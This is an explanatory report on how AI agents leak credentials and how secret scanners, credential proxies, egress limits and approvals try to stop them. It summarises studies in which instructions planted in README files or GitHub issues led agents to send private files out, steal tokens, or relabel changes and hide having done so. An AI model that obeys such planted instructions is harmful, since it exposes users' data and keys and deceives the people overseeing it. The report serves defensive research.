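The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data. Each connection needs settings, and often a key. In its *State of Secrets Sprawl* report for 2026, GitGuardian counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files in public GitHub repositories and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. The true number of valid secrets is probably higher, since the company can't test every type automatically.

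GitGuardian partly blames documentation for exposed API keys. It says popular MCP setup guides often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files or commands. A reader who follows such a guide replaces the sample value with a real key, and the finished file looks just like the example. If the reader publishes the project without removing the key, anyone can use that key.

The same report found that secrets leaked at a rate of 3.2% in code changes that developers made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% in all public changes on GitHub. This doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference, because people who use it may be less experienced, make larger changes or build more programs that need keys for AI services. GitGuardian also warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide which changes to accept and publish. A fairer comparison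 would match changes of similar size, in similar projects, by similar developers.

The company sells secret detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and its counts depend on its own detectors. By its count, public changes across GitHub contained 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But the number of changes grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per change fell by about 6%.

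Credentials also collect in the tools companies use for internal documentation. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as the messaging service Slack, the task tracker Jira and the shared-document system Confluence. People paste passwords into messages and tickets when they need to fix something quickly. An assistant that searches these tools for an answer may also retrieve a password, and if it then writes a runbook from an old repair ticket, it could include the password in the instructions.

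Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and stole credentials, gives some idea of what an agent could find on a developer's computer. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 affected machines and found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places. On average, each secret appeared about nine times, so keeping an agent away from one file may not keep it away from the secret. Of the machines analysed, 59% were automated build machines, not personal computers, and machines the attack didn't reach may hold fewer secrets.

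### Why an agent follows a setup guide

An agent can leak a secret without any attacker. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to document how a service works. The agent opens the working configuration file to learn the names of the settings and copies a secret value from it into an example. The agent's record of its actions shows which files it opened, and if the string in the new document also appears in one of them, the agent didn't invent it.

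Indirect prompt injection makes matters worse because it lets an outsider choose what the agent looks for and where it sends the result. Software installation gives the outsider a good opportunity. Most projects have a README, a file that introduces the project and usually explains how to install it. When a user tells an agent to install the project, the agent reads the README and follows its instructions. An instruction planted in the setup section looks like one more step in the procedure the user asked for.

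When an agent is only meant to summarise a web page, any instruction on the page is suspicious, and the agent can reasonably treat the whole page as data. Spotlighting marks text as data for this purpose, but it would be awkward for a README, because an agent that ignored every instruction in it could not install the software.

The agent could instead check whether each step is necessary for the installation. Installing software doesn't require sending a private file to a stranger. But honest setup guides also tell people to create keys, open configuration files, log in to remote services and download scripts. Every step of a theft therefore resembles an ordinary setup step, and the agent has to judge the steps in combination.

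### Planted instructions in 500 READMEs

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent makes this mistake. They collected 500 README files from GitHub projects, 100 for each of five programming languages, and added to each an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. Two reviewers checked that every addition looked plausible in context. The main tests used a commercial agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, that could operate a computer. Each test ran three times, each time with a different random sample of 200 files.

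The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached their server. Under the most favourable conditions, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of trials. The rate stayed high regardless of the programming language or where the instruction appeared in the file. The agent was much more cautious about emailing a file than about uploading it, although the loss to the user would be the same. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent's safety training had covered risks in messages between people better than risks in routine file operations.

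The stolen file represented personal data, and the researchers did not test credential theft. An agent might recognise a password file as more sensitive and refuse, but other demonstrations suggest that agents don't always do so. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites cases in which researchers planted text in GitHub discussions and obtained credentials from agents based on Claude Code, Gemini and GitHub Copilot.

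Sonnet 3.7 is also several generations old. Kao and colleagues ran a simulation with four other models, all now dated, and counted how often each called a function that would have leaked data. The rates ranged from 46% to 79%. They also tested other agents, including OpenDevin, which found the private file and issued the command to send it. The data didn't leak only because OpenDevin was running in a restricted environment that blocked the connection.

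#### What human readers noticed

Fifteen people each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader reported nothing abnormal. In 18, the reader noticed only grammar or unnatural phrasing. In the other three, the reader expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

The researchers asked for comments on clarity and completeness and deliberately didn't mention security, because they wanted to measure what people notice in ordinary reading. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's broader claim that people can't detect these instructions. Readers told to look for a security problem might well have found them. The readers were also few, all from one European university and mostly with technical backgrounds. Even if 18% of such people would notice the instructions, there would be about a 1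 in 20 chance that nobody in a group of 15 did.

The result is still worrying because people usually give a README an ordinary reading at most. A developer who hands the installation to an agent may not read the file at all.

#### What automatic detectors caught

Kao and colleagues then tested 12 scanners from LLM Guard, an open-source safety toolkit, and six general-purpose models acting as judges. Eight of the scanners, including the toolkit's secret scanner, caught nothing. The README contained no credential for the secret scanner to find, because a planted instruction only needs to name the file that holds a secret.

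The table shows what the other detectors flagged. "Linked file" means that the instruction was in a second document to which the README linked.

| Detector | Harmless READMEs | Instruction in README | Instruction in linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (personal data) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (program code) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (listed words) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
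| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners with high detection rates are useless here because they also flagged most of the harmless files. These scanners look for commands, addresses and file paths, and installation guides are full of them. The scanner built to detect prompt injection flagged the same share of all three groups, so its results did not help tell the groups apart.

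Three of the models did much better. GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the instructions placed directly in a README and flagged no harmless files. Their one-line prompt only asked whether the file was safe, and they might have caught more with a more careful prompt. The researchers concluded that no detector was reliable, which is fair for linked files, where no model caught more than 30%, but understates these results. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each group contained only about ten documents. A detector that flagged none of ten harmless files could still have an actual false-positive rate above 25%.

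The poor results on linked files may arise because the judge receives only the README and can't see an instruction in another document. Checking every file as the agent opens it would fix this but require many more checks. Kao and colleagues instead suggest limiting agents to one level of links. In their own tests, however, the attack worked about as well one link away as it did in the README itself, which weakens the proposal.

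### How common planted instructions are

The 85% figure applies once an agent has read a planted instruction. It doesn't measure how often agents encounter one. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They looked for instructions to AI systems in text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives when it reads the raw file.

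Hidden text was common, appearing in 102,355 of the READMEs (5.1%), and nearly always innocent. A classifier flagged 1,864 repositories for text that might influence an agent. The researchers reviewed the flagged text by hand and found hidden text aimed at AI systems in 107 of these repositories. In 80, the text was meant to shape what an agent wrote, for example by promoting the project. In 23, it restricted what agents could do. Only four contained attacks, and there were two distinct attacks, each found in two copies of a repository. Neither sought credentials. One tried to make visitors' agents buy a digital token, and the other instructed them to run a long series of operations without asking the user to confirm.

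With attacks this rare, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless READMEs would raise about 20,000 false alarms for at most four real attacks.

The study counted only hidden instructions, so it would have missed visible ones, such as a harmful step in a setup guide or the attack that Kao and colleagues tested. The true number of attacks could therefore be higher. Popular projects may also be the wrong place to look, since an attacker could publish a new repository and lure people to it. Nakibly and Babo checked 250,000 READMEs in repositories created in a single week and found no hidden attacks there either, though that sample can't rule out a targeted campaign.

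Attacks were more common in the discussions around a project. Anyone with an account can report a problem or propose a change on GitHub, and many projects now use agents to sort these messages. Among 142.7 million problem reports, proposed changes and comments, the researchers found 43 hidden attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets from the agent's working environment. One looked like an ordinary crash report but contained a hidden instruction for the project's agent to expose an access token.

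The attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 were aimed at repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Some attacks were disguised as documentation. Three reports in a Microsoft repository contained a fake runbook for triaging problems, with instructions for the agent to relabel someone else's proposed change and conceal that it had done so.

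Automatic classification was also unreliable on this material. GPT-5.6 Terra, a fairly capable model, labelled the hidden text, and the researchers then removed text from project templates. The model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32. Many of the others were notes from projects to their own agents, written in the same commanding tone as an attack. The model had also put 11 of the 43 real attacks in a different category.

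Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks by replaying them against five recent models. Each model acted as the targeted agent, with simulated tools that recorded its commands without running them. Four models never followed the attacks' instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is small and fast, as a model that reads every incoming report probably would be. It followed the instructions in eight attacks, including four of the 19 that sought secrets, and also applied labels specified in the imitation runbook.

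This is much better than the results for Sonnet 3.7, but the two tests aren't comparable. Many of the real attacks falsely claimed authority over the agent, which recent models may have learned to reject, while the planted README instructions passed as ordinary setup steps. Each model also gave only one response to each attack, so the test would have missed a model that follows the instructions only occasionally or after several steps.

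Models that resisted the attacks sometimes left messages unsorted. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 messages, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none to 16. When the researchers removed the hidden text before the models read the messages, no model obeyed an attack. Removing all hidden text would also delete the notes that a project hides for its own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only text hidden by outsiders. Neither approach would remove a harmful step that is visible in a setup guide.

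## How secret scanners work and what they miss

A credential can reach an answer from a prompt, training data or a file that an agent opened, but it always appears as a string in text, and secret scanners look for that string. Developers run open-source scanners such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog on their own code, and GitHub runs its own scanner on the code it hosts.

A scan can have up to five stages. The scanner searches for strings in a known format, tests how random they look, examines the words nearby and drops obvious placeholders. It may then check with the company that issued a key whether the key still works.

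### Matching a known format

Many services give their keys a recognisable format. An AWS access key ID, for example, usually starts with AKIA and has a fixed length. A scanner stores a pattern for each kind of key, written as a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of strings), and reports any text that matches the pattern.

AWS uses AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE as a sample key in its documentation, according to a Gitleaks tutorial from DevOps Daily. The sample has the same prefix and length as a live key, so it fits the pattern equally well. A key is live if AWS's records connect it to an account, and the string doesn't show whether they do, so a more precise pattern would not help. A person can see the word EXAMPLE at the end of this key, but other samples may have no such clue.

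Patterns produce many false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) describes SecretBench, a research dataset built by running 761 patterns over 818 GitHub repositories. The patterns found 97,479 possible secrets, of which human reviewers judged 15,084 (about 15%) to be real.

### Measuring how random a string looks

Services usually generate keys at random, so scanners also test for randomness. Most use a formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

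H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of the i-th distinct character. The result, called entropy, is in bits per character. A string that repeats one character scores 0, and the score rises as the characters become more varied.

The AWS sample has 20 characters, 14 of them distinct. The letter A appears three times, so its share is 3/20, or 0.15, and it contributes −0.15 × log₂ 0.15, or about 0.41, to the entropy. The same formula gives the other characters' contributions.

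| Characters | Times each appears | Share of the string | Contribution of each | Contribution together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.15 | 0.411 | 0.41 |
| I, O, N, E | 2 | 0.10 | 0.332 | 1.33 |
| K, S, F, D, 7, X, M, P, L | 1 | 0.05 | 0.216 | 1.94 |
| Total | | | | 3.68 |

The scanner compares this score with a threshold. One rule in a Gitleaks configuration file hosted by Leipzig University has a threshold of 1.0, with a stricter value of 3.5 as an inactive alternative. The sample key scores above both. A string with the same first four letters followed by 16 random letters and digits would score about 3.7 or 3.8 on average, so no threshold could reliably separate the sample from real keys.

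The formula counts characters but ignores their order. The first 20 letters of the alphabet score 4.32, the maximum for 20 characters, although anyone could predict them. Short strings can't score highly. The online shop's discount code, MAPLE15, has seven different characters and scores only 2.81, which is below 3.5. That is the maximum for seven characters, so a random password of that length couldn't score higher. The entropy test is therefore most useful for long, machine-generated keys, and it often misses passwords that people choose.

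### Nearby words and paired keys

The Leipzig file also lists "auth", "password" and "token" as keywords. Gitleaks first quickly searches for these words and applies the rule's pattern only if it finds one. This saves time and reduces false alarms from strings that could be almost anything on their own.

The words near a test key can distort the results of a scanner test. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Shweta Mishra (2026) first placed test keys beside the word "secret" and measured 100% detection. The word triggered general rules, which hid failures in the rules for specific kinds of key. These failures appeared only when Mishra replaced "secret" with a neutral name.

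Some scanners look for a second credential as well as a word. An AWS key ID is of little use without its longer secret key. For such pairs, the company's scanner raises an alert only if both halves are in the same file, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*. TruffleHog behaved similarly in Mishra's tests, detecting every AWS key that appeared with its companion and none that appeared alone. Ignoring a lone ID does little harm, but if the two halves are in separate files, GitHub raises no alert even though someone who finds both can use them.

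### Why scanners ignore documentation

Documentation is full of sample keys, often in the same format as real ones and with the word "password" beside them. A scanner that reports all of them will soon annoy the people who maintain the documents. Mishra ran a scanner on four open-source projects and got ten findings, all false. Six were copies of one template for a database address, with "username" and "password" where the real values would go. The scanner gave these six its highest severity rating.

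Maintainers respond by telling scanners what to ignore, and some exclusions are much riskier than others. DevOps Daily shows how to exclude the exact AWS sample key, which carries almost no risk because no live key should be identical to it. Gitleaks can also exclude any suspected secret that contains a listed word. The Leipzig file lists "client" and "endpoint", so Gitleaks would ignore a real password containing either word.

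The broadest exclusions skip whole files. The open-source project pg_trickle tells Gitleaks to skip its README, installation guide, examples and tests, along with the text files in its documentation folder. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but Gitleaks would miss a real key pasted into any of those files. GitGuardian's criticism of setup guides suggests that real keys are quite likely to appear in such files.

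TruffleHog also lets a developer suppress a single finding by adding a comment to the line. This is narrower than excluding a file, but anyone who can edit the line can add the comment.

A scanner can instead try to recognise placeholders by their appearance. *WildCode Revisited* trained a small classifier on 50,000 realistic keys and 50,000 placeholders, all produced by a program. The classifier relied mostly on how many digits a string contained and on its entropy. In a test on 15,000 more of these strings, it misclassified 44, or about 0.3%. Real strings may be harder, according to the paper. The AWS sample, for example, looks much like a real key apart from the word EXAMPLE.

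### Asking the issuer

The most direct way to check whether a key still works is to ask the company that issued it. GitHub's *Validity checks* explains that GitHub usually does this by using the key to send a simple request for information. GitHub chooses requests that cause as little disruption as possible and return no personal data. The alert then shows the key as active, inactive or unknown.

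GitHub added some AWS, Microsoft, Google and Slack keys to its validity checks in 2023, according to GitHub's *Introducing secret scanning validity checks for major cloud services* (2023). GitHub's *Secret scanning improvements to extended metadata checks* (2026) says that, for some issuers, alerts can now also show a key's owner and its creation and expiry dates, which helps a company find the person who can replace it.

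An issuer check can confirm a danger more reliably than it can rule one out. GitHub may label a key "unknown" only because it has no check for that type of key or because the check failed. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* tells users to make sure that nobody has already misused an inactive key. Many secrets have no outside issuer, such as the online shop's discount code or the password for a company's internal database.

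A working key isn't always a leak, as Stripe's published examples showed. It may take someone who knows the project to decide whether a key should be private.

### Reading the text around a key

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a scanner's alarms are false at very large scale in *Argus*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. They ran TruffleHog on more than 840,000 repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Gitee, and it produced about 4.4 million findings. Two people with security expertise judged a random sample of 2,000 findings, and a third settled disagreements. Of these, fewer than 3.4% were real secrets.

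The paper doesn't say whether TruffleHog checked its findings with the issuers, which would have removed many of the false alarms. The genuine share is also low partly because two bad rules produced 72.4% of all findings, many of them identifiers for code changes, which are long and look random. But even if all the genuine secrets came from other rules, dropping those two would raise the genuine share only to about 12%. Ignoring the findings would still be unsafe, because 3.4% of the 4.4 million, or about 150,000, were genuine.

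Wang and colleagues built a system called Argus to remove false alarms from TruffleHog's findings. Argus first checks the string itself for placeholders and formatting errors. If the string looks real, a language model can check the surrounding text for signs that the string is only an example, such as a note that the key is for teaching. If that is inconclusive, Argus checks how the rest of the project uses the key. In one case, it classified a private key as genuine because a payment program loaded the key from a file.

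Wang and colleagues tested Argus on 97 findings, which they describe as 57 real leaks and 40 false alarms. Argus had 96.36% precision and 94.64% recall. These percentages fit a tool that caught 53 of 56 leaks, not 57, and wrongly flagged two of the false alarms, so one of the published numbers seems to be slightly wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 85%.

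These scores are for all three levels together. The paper also gives scores for the first level alone and for the first two together, but those scores imply a different number of real leaks in the same test set, so they can't show how much reading the surrounding text contributes.

More than half of the test findings were real leaks, a far higher share than in TruffleHog's raw output. If Argus kept the same error rates on 2,000 raw findings that included 68 real secrets, it would report about 158 findings, about 64 of which would be real secrets. That precision of about 41% is much lower than 96%, but Argus would still be very useful, because a person would have to read 158 findings instead of 2,000.

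Rahman and colleagues tested a simpler system that gives a language model each suspected secret with a 200-character window of surrounding code. On 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, GPT-4o had 93.29% precision and 94.65% recall when given a few worked examples, compared with 82.33% and 86.33% without them. If secrets and harmless strings occurred in the same proportions as in the full SecretBench collection, precision with examples would be about 72%.

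#### When the surrounding text misleads

When a scanner uses the surrounding text to judge whether a key is real, its verdict is only as reliable as that text. In an accidental leak, the text is usually accurate, because a developer who forgets a key in a file isn't trying to hide it. But a user who asks a model for a sample configuration file has chosen the text that will surround any key in the answer, and a scanner that dismisses illustrative keys might dismiss a real one. An outsider might also influence that text through indirect prompt injection.

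This risk is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not test misleading text and no published study seems to have tested it on secret scanners. But it is plausible, because She and colleagues found that harmless passages could make guard models miss harmful questions they had previously caught.

Developers could limit the risk by letting the surrounding text lower an alert's priority but not cancel the alert if the issuer confirms the key is active, because the issuer's answer doesn't depend on how a document describes the key.

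### Small changes at the edge of a key

Even a rule for a well-known format can miss a real key. Developers usually test a rule on one or two sample keys, often written in quotation marks after a setting's name. Mishra generated many keys from each rule's pattern and placed them in 12 contexts where keys commonly appear, including configuration files, lists and web addresses.

The main test used 24 rules from GitHub Autopilot, a scanner that Mishra wrote, with 120 keys for each rule in each context. In ten of the contexts, the right rule detected at least 99.76% of the keys. With one change to the last character of the key, it detected 52.33%. A general entropy test caught another 23.17%, but rated them as less serious than the right rule did. The scanner missed the other 24.5%.

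The 52.33% is an average over the five rules whose keys can end in this way. All five checked where the key ended, and the check gave the wrong result for this ending. Two of the rules require a fixed number of characters, and they never fired. The other three allow the length to vary, so they could match the key without its last character, and they fired for 84% to 89% of the keys. Checking the shortened key with the issuer might then wrongly show a live key as inactive.

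This failure would be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If a key's last character is equally likely to be any of 64, only one key in 64 would have the ending that causes it. One common type of token can't end that way.

In one common context, Gitleaks missed every key of six of the nine types it could otherwise detect. The text right next to a key did not affect TruffleHog's results, but when each key appeared alone, TruffleHog detected only six of the ten types in the comparison, partly because it looks for companion keys.

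These results don't support a ranking of the three scanners. Each scanner detected either all or none of the 40 keys of a given type, so the 400 keys amount to only ten independent observations, and none of the differences in recall was statistically significant. The order also depended on the test material, as Autopilot had the most false alarms on text written to resemble secrets and the fewest on real code. Mishra had an interest in the result, but reported Autopilot's failures in detail and claimed no advantage for it.

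Mishra's first fix for the faulty rules looked reasonable and solved the original problem, but it made two rules miss keys they had previously detected. Another version solved the problem without this side effect and produced no extra findings in 292,527 lines of real code. Developers who change a rule should therefore retest it in many contexts, not just the one that failed.

### Where scanning happens

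The earliest useful place to scan is on a developer's own computer, before a commit (a saved change to a project's code). If the scanner finds a key there, the developer can delete it before it enters the project's history. Since March 2026, coding agents have been able to scan for secrets before they commit code or propose a change, through GitHub's MCP server, which connects AI tools to GitHub (GitHub, 2026). The feature began as a public preview and became generally available in May. It works only for repositories with GitHub's secret protection product, and only if the agent or developer runs the scan.

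The next chance to catch a secret is when a developer pushes the code to a shared repository. GitHub's *What is push protection?* describes a scanner that blocks the push when it detects a secret. The scanner also checks file uploads and changes made on GitHub's website. Scanning at this point doesn't depend on each developer remembering to do it, but it has to be fast. Argus took about 42 seconds and cost about two cents per repository. That speed is fine for a periodic audit but slow for every push.

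A scanner that reads only code will also miss keys added later, for example by an automated system that prepares the program for release. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) examined about 2,000 of one organisation's web applications and related assets, and found that 113 sent working credentials to visitors' browsers. The best scanner that only read the files found 36.6% of 194 credentials, while the best scanner that could also examine the running application found 77.8%. All nine scanners missed 13.9% of the credentials, which only a manual review found. These figures come from one organisation, and the author declares a conflict of interest as a developer.

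Scanning live traffic can produce many false alarms. According to *SecretSifter* (2026), the scanner SecretFinder found 31.8% of the credentials in one test but produced 1,402 false positives, giving it 4.3% precision. The paper's own scanner, SecretSifter, had 86.8% precision with 24 false positives, though its developer ran the test and can't share the real credentials for others to check.

#### Model answers and agents' messages

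A scanner can also check a model's answer before a user sees it. GitHub says in its documentation that push protection blocks secrets in AI-generated responses when people work through its MCP server. That protection doesn't cover the same model in another product, so a company with its own chatbot would need a separate filter, such as the AWS one that checks both prompts and answers.

The same server scans the text an agent sends when it calls a tool, for instance to post a comment, and blocks the call if the text contains a secret. GitHub (2025) gives prompt injection as a reason for this check. The user gets an explanation and may be able to override the block. An override is safe only if a person decides to use it, because an agent that has followed one planted instruction might follow another telling it to override the block.

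One GitHub page limits this protection to public repositories, while another also includes private ones covered by GitHub's Advanced Security product. The scan covers only what passes through GitHub's server. In the tests by Kao and colleagues, the agent sent a private file straight to an outside server, so GitHub's scanner would not have checked it. To catch or prevent this, a company would have to scan everything the agent sends from the computer or limit which servers it can connect to.

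### Streaming and transformed text

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing it while the model is still writing. If the scanner waits until the answer is finished, the user may already have read the key. If it checks each new piece separately, it can miss a key that is split across pieces. The scanner therefore has to keep the preceding text, and the service has to hold back anything that might be the beginning of a key.

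For a 20-character key, this delay would hardly be noticeable, but it grows when the scanner needs more evidence. A language model that reads 200 characters around a suspected key may have to wait for the text that follows it. A scanner that reports a key only when its companion is present can't decide until the companion arrives, and by then the user may have seen the first half of the pair.

Transformed text is a more serious problem, because a pattern matches a key only in its original form. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that a credential may no longer match the usual patterns after a model has encoded it. Scanners can undo some standard transformations. TruffleHog decodes several common formats and opens compressed files before it looks for secrets, according to Leon's *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, a page from the company behind the tool. But a scanner can undo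 only the changes its developers prepared for, and each extra attempt takes time and may produce new false alarms.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* proposes checking the model's hidden states, before it writes anything, for signs that it is about to use a credential. This check doesn't depend on the form of the answer, but it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial services usually don't have.

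An answer may also reveal something about a secret without containing it in any form. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens in a model's harmless answers even when the model correctly refuses to reveal the secret. The researchers trained an attacking model to exploit this, and it recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scanner has no string to match in such answers, so it is safest to keep the secret away from the model.

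### Why scanners can't detect harmful instructions

A secret scanner can't recognise harmful instructions, even in plain text. A runbook for breaking into a network consists of ordinary words and commands, which have no fixed format or unusual entropy, and no issuer can confirm that the steps would work.

A scanner that used a list of suspicious words or commands would flag many harmless technical documents, as such a list did in the README tests by Kao and colleagues. It would also miss harmful instructions that were worded differently. The exchange classifier should therefore handle the detection of harmful instructions.

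## Limiting the damage when a disclosure is missed

Classifiers and scanners examine text, so an attacker who finds the right wording or format may get past them. A company can also control which secrets a model can reach, what those secrets unlock and where an agent can send data. These limits apply whether a request looks like a chat message, a runbook or a configuration file.

### Keeping secrets out of reach

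Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. It lists files to leave out or clean before granting access, including cloud credential files and private keys.

Removing these files doesn't help with secrets that programs print as they run. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, add-ons that prepare an agent for a particular kind of task. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found. Developers often make a program print its settings to help them find a fault, and agent software passes that text, including any keys, to the model.

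### A separate service that holds the key

An agent that needs a key to do its job doesn't have to hold the key itself. A separate program, called a credential-holding service, can store the key and add it to the agent's requests after they leave the agent's environment. Anthropic recommends this arrangement, and Infisical and other vendors offer it.

Suppose the online shop has an agent that documents its delivery system, and the agent needs to look up an order with the delivery company. One call would go like this:

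1. The agent asks for order 1042. Its request contains no key, or a dummy value if the software expects one.
2. The service checks the request against the shop's rules, which might allow the agent to read orders but not delete them.
3. The service adds the real key and forwards the request to the delivery company, which handles it like any other authenticated call.
4. The service removes the key from the reply, if it appears there, and passes the rest to the agent.

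If the agent then writes a sample configuration file, it has no real key to put in it.

Suppose an instruction planted in a setup guide deceives the agent. The agent still can't copy the key, but it can look up one order after another, because the shop's rules allow each request. It could put thousands of customers' addresses in the document it is writing. If the rules also let it change orders, it could redirect parcels. The attacker can do this only through the agent, whereas a stolen key would work from any computer until the delivery company stopped accepting it.

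A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

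Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a credential-holding service that their own company sells. All 16 of their security checks gave the expected result. A program made an authenticated call to GitHub without having the key. The researchers found no key in the program's settings, in the file locations they searched or in what reached five unrelated sites. A second connection leaked nothing but didn't work, because the service put the key in the wrong part of the request.

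This is reasonable evidence that the key stayed hidden from that program, but nobody in the test tried to trick an agent into misusing the connection. Kenney and colleagues also gave their own risk ratings on a scale up to 25. They estimate that the service cuts the risk of someone sending a key to the wrong site from 20 to 4, but cuts the risk from a key with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

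The service also becomes a valuable target because it holds everyone's keys. *Credentials & Connections*, the documentation for one such product, says the product stores keys unencrypted unless the customer turns on an encrypted vault.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A deceived agent can do only what its credentials allow. If the shop's key can read orders but not change them, the agent can't redirect parcels. If the key expires after 15 minutes, someone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse within those 15 minutes, which may be long enough for an automated attack.

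*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes granting an agent authority just in time, after it proposes a specific action and a separate system checks the user, the policy and the call. The agent needs a credential to make that first request, but this credential only proves its identity, since one that also carried permissions could become a master key.

Deciding in advance which permissions a task will need is hard. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to automate the decision for 600 tasks at an invented company. Noyan weighted each of 15 possible permissions from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

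In 21 of 100 test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed, so it would have had to fail or ask a person. The 84.4% figure also counts these mistaken removals as reductions in risk. With Claude Haiku 4.5 making the predictions, only 11 tasks lost a needed permission, but 42 received one they didn't need, compared with 23 for the small model at similar settings. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model achieved this at any setting.

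The model's predictions also depend on the wording of the task description, which an attacker may have influenced. Noyan acknowledges that a poisoned description would lead the model to grant too much. The department limits don't have this weakness, but they remove much less.

Even an agent with suitable permissions may use more of them than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

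### Limits on outgoing data

A company can restrict an agent's connections to a list of approved domains. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how data leaves an agent that reads a malicious web page. In 480 runs with a small open-weight model, the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time. In 95% of those cases, checks on the agent's answer detected nothing, because the data left in a separate web request and the answer looked harmless. Domain lists worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. This agrees with the README experiment, in which one deceived agent failed to send out data only because its environment blocked the connection.

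A domain list can't stop an agent from sending data to an approved site. A coding agent will often need GitHub, for example, where it could post a secret in a public comment. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company's automated workflows guard against this by giving the agent no secrets and letting it read from GitHub but only propose changes. After the agent finishes, the workflow checks the type and number of proposed changes against fixed rules and removes any secrets it detects. The owner might, for instance, allow no more than three proposed code changes per run.

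GitHub describes a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and project files, and setting these up inside a sealed environment would mean approving more download sites, any of which could receive leaked data. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read most of the host machine's files but hides selected folders. The agent can then use the tools already installed there, but it could still read a secret in a folder that nobody thought to hide.

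### Asking a person first

According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the joint guidance also says that people should approve high-impact actions. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for actions including deletions, bulk exports, publication outside the company and changes to permissions. At the shop, a person would then see a request to export thousands of addresses before the export went through.

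Approval works only if the person sees the action itself, since a deceived agent may describe it as routine. Reviewing requests also takes time, and people who receive dozens a day will probably stop reading them carefully. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would avoid much of the danger but also rule out a lot of the work companies want agents to do.

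### Fingerprints of a company's own secrets

A company that scans answers for its own secrets can store a fingerprint of each secret instead of giving the scanner a readable list. A fingerprint is a value calculated from a string by a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The scanner calculates fingerprints for pieces of an answer and looks for matches with the stored ones.

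For MAPLE15, which has seven characters, the scanner would take characters 1 to 7 of the answer, then 2 to 8, and so on. An answer of 2,000 characters contains 1,994 such pieces. Someone who stole the fingerprints could work out a short code by trying likely codes until one matched, so the company should include a private value when calculating the fingerprints.

A simpler method is to compare the text directly with the stored secrets. Straylight-AI, an open-source service that holds credentials, checks for both known patterns and stored values. Either method misses secrets that the company hasn't registered, such as a key that a customer pasted in or that the model memorised, and secrets that the model has encoded or disclosed in pieces.

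A related test suggests that this kind of matching can miss many attacks. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* placed fake credentials in models' prompts and searched the answers for them. The search detected 30% of attacks, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The 30% may understate the search's value, because attacks that failed to extract a credential left nothing to find. But the search covered only text, not the commands an agent sends to its tools, where a key may be more likely to leak.

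### Decoy credentials

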